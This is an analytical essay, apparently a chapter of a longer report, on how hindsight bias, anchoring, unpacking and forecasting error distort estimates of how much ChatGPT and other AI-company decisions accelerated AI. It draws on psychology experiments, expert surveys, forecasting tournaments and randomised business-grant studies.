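Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three beliefs: "I said it would happen", "it had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". These beliefs can change independently. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated an outcome as less inevitable and less foreseeable after learning it than they had before. Yet they still remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been.

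The difference between inevitable and foreseeable matters when people might be blamed. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who had control over something that went badly tend to deny that they could have foreseen it, while bystanders tend to claim that they knew all along. Trying to explain a bad outcome can also make it seem more inevitable. A developer who regrets the AI race might therefore say both that it was bound to happen and that nobody could have seen it coming. Both can be true, since an event such as an earthquake can be inevitable but hard to predict. But each claim reduces the developer's responsibility, and a developer could come to believe both without evidence for either.

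People who opposed the release of ChatGPT are bystanders in this sense. They may remember having predicted a race more confidently than they did.

### The Cuban missile crisis

For *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked professional observers of world politics about events that might have gone differently. Unlike the students in Jerusalem, who had no reason to care about the Gurkhas, these observers had spent their careers explaining history. One of the events was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

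A "covering law" is a general rule that explains many particular events. One example is the theory that nuclear weapons prevent war between the countries that have them, because leaders on both sides know how destructive a war would be. An expert who accepts this theory can easily explain why the crisis ended peacefully. Tetlock and Lebow found that experts who were committed to such theories and liked simple explanations tended to reject scenarios in which history nearly went differently. If one angry general could have started a nuclear war, the theory is either wrong or much less certain than its supporters believe.

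Experts can reject a near miss in three ways. They can say the small change was less plausible than it looks, for example because President Kennedy would never have followed his more warlike advisers. They can say the change wouldn't have led to war. Or they can accept that it would have changed events for a while, but argue that something else would soon have led to the same outcome. "If OpenAI hadn't done it, somebody else would have" is an argument of the third kind.

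Any of these arguments could be right. If deterrence works as well as its supporters think, the crisis was less dangerous than it looked. But a committed expert can always find one of the three, so an expert's doing so is weak evidence of how close the war was.

Tetlock and Lebow also asked experts to estimate how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent ending were at successive points in the crisis. At any point, the two probabilities should add up to 100%. The totals were only slightly above 100% when experts judged all the violent endings together, but well above it when they judged six kinds of violent ending separately, distinguished by things such as whether anyone used nuclear weapons.

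Splitting a possibility into detailed scenarios like this is called unpacking. A vague possibility such as "some kind of war" brings few reasons to mind, but people give some probability to each detailed story, such as "a Soviet officer fires on an American ship, and the Americans bomb the missile sites". An expert might give peace 70% and war 30%, and then give each of six kinds of war 10%. The probability of war has then doubled to 60% and the total is 130%, although the expert has learned nothing new about 1962.

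At least one of these judgments must be wrong because they total 130%, but the total doesn't show which. The original 30% may have been too low because the expert had overlooked some ways a war could have started, or the later 60% may have been too high because the stories were vivid. Dividing everything by 1.3 brings the total to 100% and puts war at 46%, but this uses no evidence about the crisis, so it gives no reason to think 46% is closer to the truth than 30%.

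In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the experts most open to alternatives were also more prone to the unpacking error. Open-mindedness protects people from seeing what happened as inevitable, but it may lead them to overestimate how easily history could have gone differently. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) still praises "self-subverting" thinkers, such as a conservative who admires President Reagan but grants that the Soviet Union might have disintegrated without him. He associates this habit with superforecasters, the people who did best in a large forecasting tournament.

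### Both errors in judgments about AI

Many people now find it obvious that someone was going to scale up language models. The models improved smoothly with size, computing power kept getting cheaper, and several rich companies could pay for it. OpenAI researchers had published curves showing the improvement in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in January 2020. People who know how well GPT-4 worked may give those curves too much weight, just as students who knew of a British victory found the officers' caution important. Someone looking at the same curves in 2020 could reasonably have wondered whether they would continue, whether lower error rates would make the models useful, and whether anyone would pay for the next model.

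The paper proves that a few researchers expected larger models to be better, but not that anyone outside OpenAI was about to spend heavily on them. Better evidence would be several groups independently setting out to do so at the same time. Dario Amodei's recollection that scaling seemed very unlikely to most people in 2019 and 2020 suggests that others were not about to, but he was recalling this in 2025, and the recollection flatters him.

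Hindsight can also lead people to exaggerate the effect of a decision. The effect depends on two probabilities, the chance of a race with ChatGPT and the chance of a race without it. Suppose that in October 2022 a well-informed person would have put these at 70% and 40%, so that releasing ChatGPT raised the chance of a race by 30 points. After the race has started, hindsight might change them in either of these ways:

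| | Race with ChatGPT | Race without ChatGPT | Effect of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged in October 2022 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Later: "A race was coming anyway" | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| Later: "ChatGPT was bound to start a race" | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

The numbers are invented. Both later judges see the race as more predictable than it was, but one thinks ChatGPT hardly mattered and the other thinks it mattered enormously. So hindsight bias doesn't always favour companies that want to deny their influence.

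The second of these mistakes is easy to make because people prefer a single cause, often a person's deliberate act. Roese and Vohs point out that thinking about alternatives can even increase hindsight bias if it supplies a satisfying explanation. For example, "If she had trained harder, she would have won" makes an athlete's defeat look predictable. "If OpenAI had waited, there would have been no race" similarly makes the race look predictable, but it leaves out GPT-4, image generators and the money Microsoft had already invested.

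Now take someone who imagines a world without ChatGPT in detail. Google keeps its chatbots private to protect its search business, Anthropic keeps Claude back, OpenAI sells GPT-4 only to businesses, investors lose interest when interest rates rise, and the race begins years later. Each step is believable. But if each of these four steps has a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all four is

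0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, or 24%

The story feels more likely than that because added details make it easier to picture, even though they can only make it less probable. If its author adds four or five more like it and gives each 20%, a long delay will look almost certain.

It is just as easy to list ways the race could have started early: GPT-4 astonishes the public in March, a start-up with nothing to lose releases a chatbot, or an employee leaks one. A person who estimates the chance of an early race this way should then estimate the chance of a late one with equal care and check that the two total 100%. If they total 140%, imagining the scenarios has inflated at least one of the estimates beyond what the evidence supports. A total of 100% wouldn't prove the estimates accurate, since 90% for an early race and 10% for a late one would pass the test, and so would the reverse.

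### Why did Karnofsky change his mind?

In mid-2022, Holden Karnofsky was considerably more negative about the idea of a careful AI company because he worried that it might speed up AI. By the time he wrote in favour of it in 2023, ChatGPT was out, and he thought another company would add much less acceleration.

His own explanation is that circumstances had changed. A company that joins a race already under way probably speeds it up less than a company that starts one. If so, both of his judgments could be right, because he was judging different situations.

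He may also have learned from events. If he had learned that newcomers made little difference between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, as he argued in 2023, he should also have concluded that he had worried too much in 2022.

Hindsight is another possible explanation. Once the race had begun, he may have come to see it as inevitable and to think that no single company could have mattered much. Learning and hindsight would both lower his estimate of the danger in 2022, but only learning would do so because of evidence.

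To tell these apart, we could ask him in 2023 how much a new company would have sped up AI if ChatGPT had not yet come out, and compare the answer with what he wrote in mid-2022:

| Explanation | His 2023 answer about a world before ChatGPT | What should support it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed circumstances | About the same as in 2022 | A lower estimate only for companies that joined after ChatGPT |
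| Learning | Different from 2022 | Specific facts that he didn't have in 2022 |
| Hindsight | Lower than in 2022 | Nothing except that the race happened |

His comment fits the first row best because he tied his change of view to ChatGPT's release and didn't say his earlier worry had been mistaken. But several explanations could be true at once, and the comment contains no figure for either year.

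Karnofsky is also describing his earlier view from memory, so even the size of the change is uncertain. People usually remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, which would make him understate his earlier worry. But people also tend to remember having expected what happened, and since a race did follow, that would make him overstate it. A note from mid-2022 with an estimate and his reasons would settle what he thought then. His wife's position at Anthropic can't easily explain the change, because she was already one of its founders in 2022, although her shares may have been worth more a year later.

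People who try to remember accurately still need such a note. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people said how confident they were before doing a task and later recalled what they had said. The confidence they recalled had shifted toward their actual performance by 0.36 standard deviations, and training them to judge their own thinking made no significant difference.

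### Emails from before the race

Lawsuits have made some older records public, including an email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

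Altman made this argument beforehand, so it can't be a product of hindsight or an excuse he invented later for what OpenAI did. But he was also trying to interest a rich man in a new laboratory, so he had a reason to make the argument whether or not he was sure of it.

OpenAI's lead in AI did not look inevitable to Musk, one of its founders. In December 2018 he told the company's leaders in an email that its chance of being relevant compared with Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind was 0%, "not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. OpenAI published the email in 2024 in its reply to his lawsuit. Musk's forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, since OpenAI's resources did change dramatically when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. He also had a reason to sound gloomy about OpenAI's future alone, because he had wanted it to join his car company, Tesla.

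A third email bears more directly on what would have happened without OpenAI. In June 2019, a month before that investment, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about Google's lead in training AI models and thought Microsoft was several years behind. The email became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. It suggests that Microsoft could not quickly have replaced OpenAI's work with its own. It also shows that fear of Google was driving Microsoft's decisions more than three years before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have started that rivalry, even if it made it much fiercer.

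These emails are a poor sample of what people believed. The parties to a lawsuit look for messages that help their case, and nobody has a reason to publish messages in which people expected nothing in particular. This is less of a problem when people publish forecasts of AI benchmark results before the results are known.

Even a perfect record of what people expected wouldn't show what would have happened otherwise. Almost nobody at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular, but a popular chatbot may still have been certain to appear within a year. People can also confidently predict an event that happens only by luck. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) gives a related warning that people who remember the past as free of surprises may face many surprises in the future.

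Plans can be more useful than expectations. If Google had drawn up a budget and launch schedule for 2023 before ChatGPT came out, they would show what it intended to do if nothing unusual happened. Comparing them with what Google spent and released would give a first estimate of how much ChatGPT changed its behaviour. That estimate would still be too high if GPT-4 would have forced Google to abandon the same plans in March anyway.

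## How far do anchors and forecasting errors distort the estimates?

Even someone with no stake in any AI company and a perfect memory of 2022 would have to start an estimate somewhere, often from a figure someone else has given. That figure can become an anchor, so that the final estimate ends up too close to it.

### The wheel of fortune

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at. They then asked for the percentage itself. The number on the wheel had no bearing on the answer, but the median estimate was 25% among people who saw it stop at 10 and 45% among people who saw it stop at 65.

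We can measure the pull of the anchor by dividing the difference between the answers by the difference between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36, or 36%

The result, called the anchoring index, would be zero if people ignored the wheel and 100% if they just repeated its number.

Anchoring is easy to reproduce. *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, ranks it among the most robust findings in psychology and says 20 people are enough for a classroom demonstration. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues found in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996) that warning people about anchors didn't protect them, though knowing more about the subject helped.

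Anchors affect experts' estimates too. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (Northcraft and Neale, 1987), estate agents toured a real house and read an information packet in which the researchers had varied the asking price. The agents' valuations moved by 41% of the difference between the asking prices, compared with 48% for business students. Some of that shift may be sensible, since an asking price is usually some evidence of a house's value. But irrelevant numbers also affect experts. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of 9 gave about eight months on average, and those who rolled 3 gave about five, so the sentences differed by roughly 50% of the difference between the rolls.

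### Anchors in estimates of acceleration

No study appears to have tested whether anchors affect estimates of how much a decision sped up AI, so what follows is inferred from anchoring studies that used house prices, dice and wheels. Estate agents find out what their houses sell for, but nobody finds out how much ChatGPT changed the date of AGI, so people who estimate such effects probably resist anchors no better than the agents did.

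The first number posted in a discussion is a likely anchor. Paul Christiano guessed that ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, and Oliver Habryka answered 8–16 weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that Habryka would have written 20 weeks if he had seen no other figure, but moved 40% of the way toward the middle of Christiano's range. He would have written 13 weeks. If Habryka had instead posted 20 weeks first and Christiano had moved 40% of the way toward that number, Christiano would have written 9.5 weeks instead of 2.5. Their estimates would then have differed by a factor of about two instead of five, with no change in their private beliefs.

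Habryka may have set the earlier anchor. In his first conversion into time, Christiano started from a 2–5% rise in investment, a figure that came entirely from Habryka's guesses.

Moving toward someone else's number can also be reasonable. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and had thought about the question, so his figure was informative in a way that a number from a wheel of fortune isn't. We can't tell from the discussion how much of any movement was learning and how much was anchoring.

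Anchoring also makes a group look more reliable than it is. If ten judges with no shared bias work independently, and their estimates have a standard deviation of six weeks, the average has a typical error of 1.9 weeks. If the other nine see the first judge's answer and move 40% of the way toward it, the typical error of the average rises to 3.0 weeks, the same as for four independent judges. Yet the nine agree more closely, with the standard deviation of their answers falling from six weeks to 3.6.

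"Three months" comes up suspiciously often in this debate. The critic of Anthropic said the company had sped up AI by at least three months, simeon_c estimated three months for Claude 3, and another writer estimated that rivals could have gained at most three months by copying Claude 3. These people may have influenced one another. They may also have chosen three months because a quarter of a year is a convenient length of time.

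Published arrival dates are another possible anchor. If a judge anchors on the same published date for the world with the decision and the world without it, the anchor cancels in the subtraction, unless the judge thinks in percentages. Suppose that in early 2023 someone believed ChatGPT would speed up all later progress by 1%. The same belief implies a speedup of about 4.4 months with an arrival date of 2060, 2.9 months with 2047, and about two weeks with 2027.

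Forecast dates can shift within months. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human research staff. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November he and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, so it is a poor starting point for judging a pause's effect unless the judge notices that assumption.

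A judge can also anchor on the current trend by assuming that it would have been the same without the decision. For example, AI systems might gain 10 points a year on a test before a product's release and 15 points a year afterwards. They would then gain 30 points in the two years after the release. A judge who extends the old trend concludes that those points would have taken three years without the product, so it saved a year. A judge who joined the field later and thinks 15 points a year is normal concludes that it saved no time. The true answer might lie between these two estimates, or outside them if progress would have slowed without the product.

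The trend seems to have changed again in 2026. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range because Anthropic withheld the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The range affects any estimate of a delay in "months of progress", since three months of progress at the old rate take about ten weeks at 1.3 times that rate, six weeks at double and one month at three times.

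### The same experts, decades apart

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It asks about dates in two ways. Some respondents get fixed probabilities and give years, such as the year by which an achievement has a 50% chance of happening. Others get fixed years and give probabilities. The project's *FAQ* says that it assigns each respondent one version at random and uses it throughout.

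People seem to expect AI later when they are asked for its probability by a fixed year than when they are asked for the year it reaches a fixed probability, though both questions should produce the same forecasts. In the 2016 survey, researchers who were asked when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything gave a median answer of 40 years. Those who were asked for the chance of this happening within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%, when 50% would have been consistent. The fixed years may act as anchors, or people may be reluctant to give high probabilities to something so strange.

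Publishing a single date requires combining the two kinds of answer. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst has to guess a whole curve from these and then merge it with everyone else's. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve several judgment calls, so a headline date such as "2047" depends partly on the analyst's choices.

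Asking about tasks instead of occupations makes a much bigger difference. One question asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. These are the years by which researchers, taken together, saw a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
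| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts asked the 2024 questions in December 2024 but published the answers only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports those answers.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes the researchers who ran the 2023 survey as saying that, insofar as the questions about tasks and occupations refer to the same event, the gap between the answers "would seem to be a framing effect". A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), says instead that automating all labour also requires companies to put the machines to work.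 That would explain a delay, but the question asks when occupations could be automated. Some respondents may have misread it as asking when they will be.

Wording doesn't change every answer this much. In 2023 AI Impacts asked in four different ways about the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the fourth.

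The survey is also an imperfect sample of people who know about AI. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 survey and received answers from about 10% of them, and the analysis covered 1,580 people. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

These surveys can't measure acceleration directly, because a forecast can change even if the date of the event doesn't. AI Impacts ran one survey in summer 2022 and the next in October 2023. ChatGPT came out in between, and the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. Researchers had seen what language models could do and mostly concluded that they had been wrong about the date all along. If ChatGPT had really brought the date forward by a month, that month would be about 0.6% of the 13 years, and nobody could separate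 it from the rest of the shift.

### How have forecasts of AI fared?

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can't be scored yet, but shorter-term ones can. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been settled.

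Four of those questions concerned AI's performance on tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; QuALITY, questions about long texts; and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level that AI systems reached in July 2025. These are the probabilities that forecasters had given, on average, to what actually happened:

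| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so more. The four results in the table are closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones, because anyone who underestimated how much language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. Multiplying each group's probabilities gives 0.2% for the experts and about one in 32,000 for the superforecasters, but those would be the chances of all four results only if the results were independent.

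Forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on these questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions.

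Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen. A trend can be a good anchor for a forecast, but it is a worse one for a counterfactual because it already includes the effects of the decision, which the judge is trying to remove.

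In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and the long-term risks they expected. It would therefore be rash to trust someone's estimate of how much OpenAI sped up AI just because they predicted the MATH score accurately.

The institute now also runs a regular panel of AI experts. The median expert on it expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, according to Portfolio, but the public expected less than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts think generative AI will assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. The disagreement between the experts and the company heads alone doesn't show who is wrong, because the company heads have a reason to promise fast progress, but the tournament's experts were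 too cautious about AI.

Such answers can also be hard to interpret correctly. A summary in *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on a forum, gave the average expert's chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 as 23% and of slow progress as 28%. A reader objected that this probably misreported the answers, because the question had asked what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%.

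### Can a bad forecaster judge a difference?

Suppose that someone forecasts two dates, one for transformative AI with the release of ChatGPT (*A*) and one without it (*B*). The acceleration is *B* − *A*, and its uncertainty depends on how closely the errors in the two dates move together:

variance of (*B* − *A*) = variance of *A* + variance of *B* − 2 × covariance of *A* and *B*

The covariance is large when a world in which *A* comes late is also one in which *B* comes late. If each date has a standard deviation of eight years and the correlation between them is *r*, this becomes

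variance of (*B* − *A*) = 2 × 8² × (1 − *r*)

The standard deviation of the difference is the square root of that:

| Correlation between the two dates | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 years |
| 0.9 | 3.6 years |
| 0.99 | 14 months |
| 0.999 | 4.3 months |
| 0.99995 | 1 month |

Even a correlation of 0.99 leaves an uncertainty of 14 months, much larger than Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks or Habryka's of 8–16 weeks. Reducing the uncertainty to a month requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Nobody can intuitively distinguish 0.99 from 0.99995, and people who forecast AI usually give whole years. Someone who answers "2040" to both questions may believe that the release made no difference, or that it made a difference of five months.

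Asking for two dates is therefore a bad way to find a small difference. Taking the dates from different surveys would be even worse, since changing the wording from "tasks" to "occupations" moved the 2024 answer by 56 years.

The judge can do better by estimating the difference directly. Most of what makes the arrival date uncertain would be the same with or without ChatGPT, such as whether language models need some new idea to become generally intelligent, or whether a war cuts off the supply of chips. The judge can consider how many weeks of investment the release brought forward without knowing these things. People who simulate arrival dates can do something similar by giving both worlds the same random events. The very high correlation between the two dates then follows from assuming that everything else stays the same, so nobody has to guess it.

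Forecasters who poorly predicted AI scores on MATH and MMLU might still estimate well how much a decision sped up AI. If someone expects AGI 20 years too late both with and without the decision, the error cancels when one date is subtracted from the other.

But the same mistake can affect the difference in another way. In the simple model of investment, an extra 5% saves 2.3 weeks if investment triples every year and 3.7 weeks if it only doubles. Someone who expects investment to double every year when it actually triples would forecast AI too late and overestimate the time saved by about 60%. A bad forecast of the date is therefore also a reason to doubt the estimated difference.

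Asking directly also reintroduces the problem of anchors. In a survey that OpenAI reported in November 2026, 250 people imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% expected AI to bring it sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that this measures expectations, not observed acceleration. Giving everyone the same ten-year baseline makes the answers easier to compare, because respondents can't disagree about when the discovery would happen without AI. But it also gives them a number to adjust from and prevents them from reporting that AI would save more than ten years.

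When nobody supplies a date, people may start from the world they know and adjust it. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who adjust from a starting point tend to stop too soon. If so, someone who imagines a world without ChatGPT this way will tend to leave it too similar to the real one and underestimate ChatGPT's effect, whether it sped AI up or slowed it down. But asking "How much sooner did AI arrive because of ChatGPT?" suggests that the answer isn't zero. Nobody has measured which of these influences is stronger.

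The most serious weakness of a direct estimate is that it includes only the effects the judge thought of. Suppose again that without ChatGPT the public would have discovered language models when GPT-4 came out, 104 days later, and that the pass-through is between 10% and 50%. The release then brought transformative AI forward by 10 to 52 days, a narrow range compared with a standard deviation of 14 months. But if ChatGPT also led governments to pass laws that delay transformative AI by 60 days, the release delayed it overall by 8 to 50 days. Estimating the pass-through more carefully would not have revealed this error.

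## How accurate are counterfactual judgments where they can be checked?

Nobody can check an estimate of how much ChatGPT sped up AI, but economists can check similar estimates when a lottery decides who receives something. On average, the winners would have done as well as the losers if they had not won, so researchers can ask winners to guess how they would have done and compare the guesses with what happened to the losers.

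### A $50,000 prize

In 2011 Nigeria's president launched YouWiN!, a competition for people who wanted to start or expand a business. In its first year almost 24,000 people applied and 1,200 won grants averaging $50,000. The organisers drew 729 of the winners at random from 1,841 semi-finalists, according to the World Bank.

The prize made a large difference. Among applicants who wanted to start a firm, winners were 37 percentage points more likely than losers to be running one three years after applying. They were also 23 points more likely to have at least ten workers, which 11% of the losers did. Among applicants who already had a firm, winning raised its chance of survival by 20 points.

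At that point the economist David McKenzie asked both groups to imagine the opposite result. Interviewers told winners to imagine that they had not won, and asked for the "percent chance" that they would be running a business today, as the World Bank's record of the survey shows. They also asked how many employees and what monthly sales the person would have. These are the results McKenzie (2016) reports in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*:

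| | Effect of winning on the chance of running a firm | Effect of winning on employees and sales |
|---|---|---|
| Winners, imagining that they had lost | Overestimated | Overestimated |
| Losers, imagining that they had won | Roughly right | Greatly overestimated |

McKenzie warns that the one outcome the losers judged well, whether they would be running a firm, may have been easy to judge. If 95% of winners are running a firm, a loser who thinks that winning would have guaranteed a firm is wrong by only five percentage points. Employee numbers and sales have no such ceiling, so guesses about them can be further off. Even among winners who had set out to start a firm, only about a third had ten or more workers. A loser who imagines winning may picture one of these larger firms and overlook the other two thirds of winners.

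OpenAI's leaders are in much the same position as McKenzie's winners when they consider how the company would have done without ChatGPT. Dario Amodei was in the losers' position when he said that holding back Claude in 2022 had "real commercial consequences" for Anthropic. He may be right, but McKenzie's losers suggest that people can easily exaggerate how well they would have done with an advantage they didn't get. The comparison is loose because Anthropic chose to wait, while the Nigerian losers were picked by lottery.

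McKenzie found that people's guesses couldn't reliably identify which groups of participants had benefited most from the prize. This matters because biased guesses could still be useful if they ranked cases correctly, as they would if everyone simply doubled the prize's effect. Someone who exaggerates the effects of both ChatGPT and Claude 3 may therefore not know which effect was larger.

In the World Bank's *What's New in Measuring Subjective Expectations?*, McKenzie points out that the Nigerian businesses were changing rapidly. Even ordinary business forecasts are hard. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2022), in *Rationalizing entrepreneurs' forecasts*, studied 7,463 American entrepreneurs and found that only 13% could predict their own sales over the next three months to within 10%. But bias accounted for just 7.3% of the mean squared error, and the rest was noise. The Americans' forecasts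 were too high about as often as too low, so the errors mostly cancelled out in the average. In the Nigerian study, errors remained in the average because both groups tended to exaggerate the prize's effect on growth. The two studies asked different people different questions, but together they suggest that judging what would have happened otherwise adds a bias to the usual difficulty of predicting a business.

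### Did the training help?

McKenzie's interviewers asked for numbers, but most organisations that want to know whether a programme worked ask participants a vaguer question, such as whether it helped them. The Upjohn Institute, an American employment research centre, notes that such questions are already widely used.

In the late 1980s, the American government ran an experiment on its main job-training programme for disadvantaged people. Researchers randomly assigned 20,601 applicants, usually offering the programme to two thirds and withholding it from the rest. About 18 months later, interviewers asked those who had taken part in the programme whether it had helped them get a job or perform better at work.

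Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2006), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared the answers with two estimates of how much trainees had gained. The first used differences between subgroups to see whether the kinds of people who gained most also gave the best ratings. The second assumed that training didn't change anyone's earnings rank, so a trainee who earned more than 70% of the other trainees would also have earned more than 70% of the control group if she had been in it. If people at that rank earned $12,000 with the programme and $11,000 without it, her estimated gain was $1,000.

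Smith and colleagues found little sign that people who had gained more from the programme were more likely to say it had helped. In the 2020 version of their paper, they describe the participants' ratings as unrelated to the experimental estimates.

The trainees may have been better judges than this suggests. Training might turn a low earner into a high one, which would make the assumption about ranks false. Even a randomised experiment can't show what a particular trainee would have earned without the programme, so some trainees may have known things about their own gains that the estimates missed. They may also have considered benefits other than pay. And since they could answer only yes or no, someone who gained $50 and someone who gained $5,000 might have given the same answer.

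But trainees whose earnings had risen since before the programme were more likely to say it had helped. A rise in earnings is a poor guide to the programme's effect, because many people qualified by having had a low income over the previous six months, and their earnings may have recovered without training. Suppose a woman earned $300 a month when she enrolled, shortly after losing her job, and earns $900 a month 18 months later. If similar women without training recovered to $850, the programme accounts for only $50 of her $600 monthly increase.

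Stanford HAI made the same mistake when it suggested calling the whole rise in generative AI funding from 2022 to 2023 "the ChatGPT effect".

Ratings also depended on the type of training people had received. Smith and colleagues think that some participants may have relied on a general theory, such as that expensive services help more than cheap ones, rather than on their own experience. Classroom training in a trade usually cost the most, while job-search help cost much less. Someone who reasons that ChatGPT must have greatly accelerated AI because it was so famous, or because Microsoft spent so much on OpenAI, is relying on a similar theory, which may be true, but their judgment can be no more reliable than that theory.

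### A hundred women like you

An experiment in Nairobi had a more encouraging result. It involved 905 young women from three poor neighbourhoods who had applied to a programme for new entrepreneurs. Researchers randomly offered some a "microfranchise", which combined training, equipment and a mentor to help them open a salon or a food cart. The researchers offered others about $239 in cash to use as they liked, and the rest got nothing.

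Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues (2017), in *A Firm of One's Own*, asked women in the first two groups to imagine 100 women like themselves who had applied but not got in. How many were now running their own business? They then asked the same question about 100 women who had got in. The difference between the two answers is the effect the woman believes the programme had. These are the average beliefs, next to the effects that the researchers measured 14 to 22 months after the programmes:

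| Programme | Measured effect on self-employment | Effect participants believed it had |
|---|---|---|
| Microfranchise | 11.9 points | 12.3 points |
| Cash grant | 12.9 points | 10.6 points |

The match is partly luck, because the measured effects are uncertain. The reported significance levels suggest that the true effect of the microfranchise could plausibly have been from about 5 to 19 points, so an average belief of 7 or 17 points would also have been consistent with the experiment. The beliefs are also averages over many women, so individuals could have been badly wrong in both directions. Still, the women clearly knew that the programmes had a substantial effect and had a good idea of its size.

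They were less accurate about how common each kind of work was. Women from both programmes seemed to overestimate how many people were self-employed and underestimate how many worked for someone else. But they made similar errors about women who had got in and women who hadn't, so the errors mostly cancelled out in the difference between the two groups. For example, if 24% of women without the programme and 36% of women with it run a business, someone who overestimates both figures by ten points still gets the 12-point difference right.

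The errors would not have cancelled if the researchers had compared the women's beliefs with measured outcomes. Subtracting the imagined 34% from the real 36% would make the programme look almost useless. People make the same kind of comparison when they subtract what they think AI investment would have been in 2023 without ChatGPT from what it actually was. Any general tendency to overestimate or underestimate investment then becomes an error in the estimated effect. It would be safer to estimate both outcomes from the same starting point, for example by asking what one would have predicted in October 2022 for investment in 2023, with and without ChatGPT's release.

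Brudevold-Newman and colleagues also asked the women how likely they themselves would be to have their own business if they had never joined the programme. These answers were much less accurate. Women from the microfranchise programme rated their own chances so highly that, if they were right, the programme had reduced self-employment. In the example above, this would happen if they put their chance of having a business without the programme at 40% when only 36% of them run one now.

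This is the most useful comparison in the study because the same women, judging the same programme and the same outcome, did well when asked about women like themselves and badly when asked about themselves. In the 2023 version of the paper, Brudevold-Newman and colleagues write that women who had been through the microfranchise programme saw themselves as destined to become entrepreneurs, and attribute this to hindsight bias. The tendency was far weaker among women who had received only cash. Women who have learned to cut hair and run a salon may find it hard to imagine what they would have done without the training.

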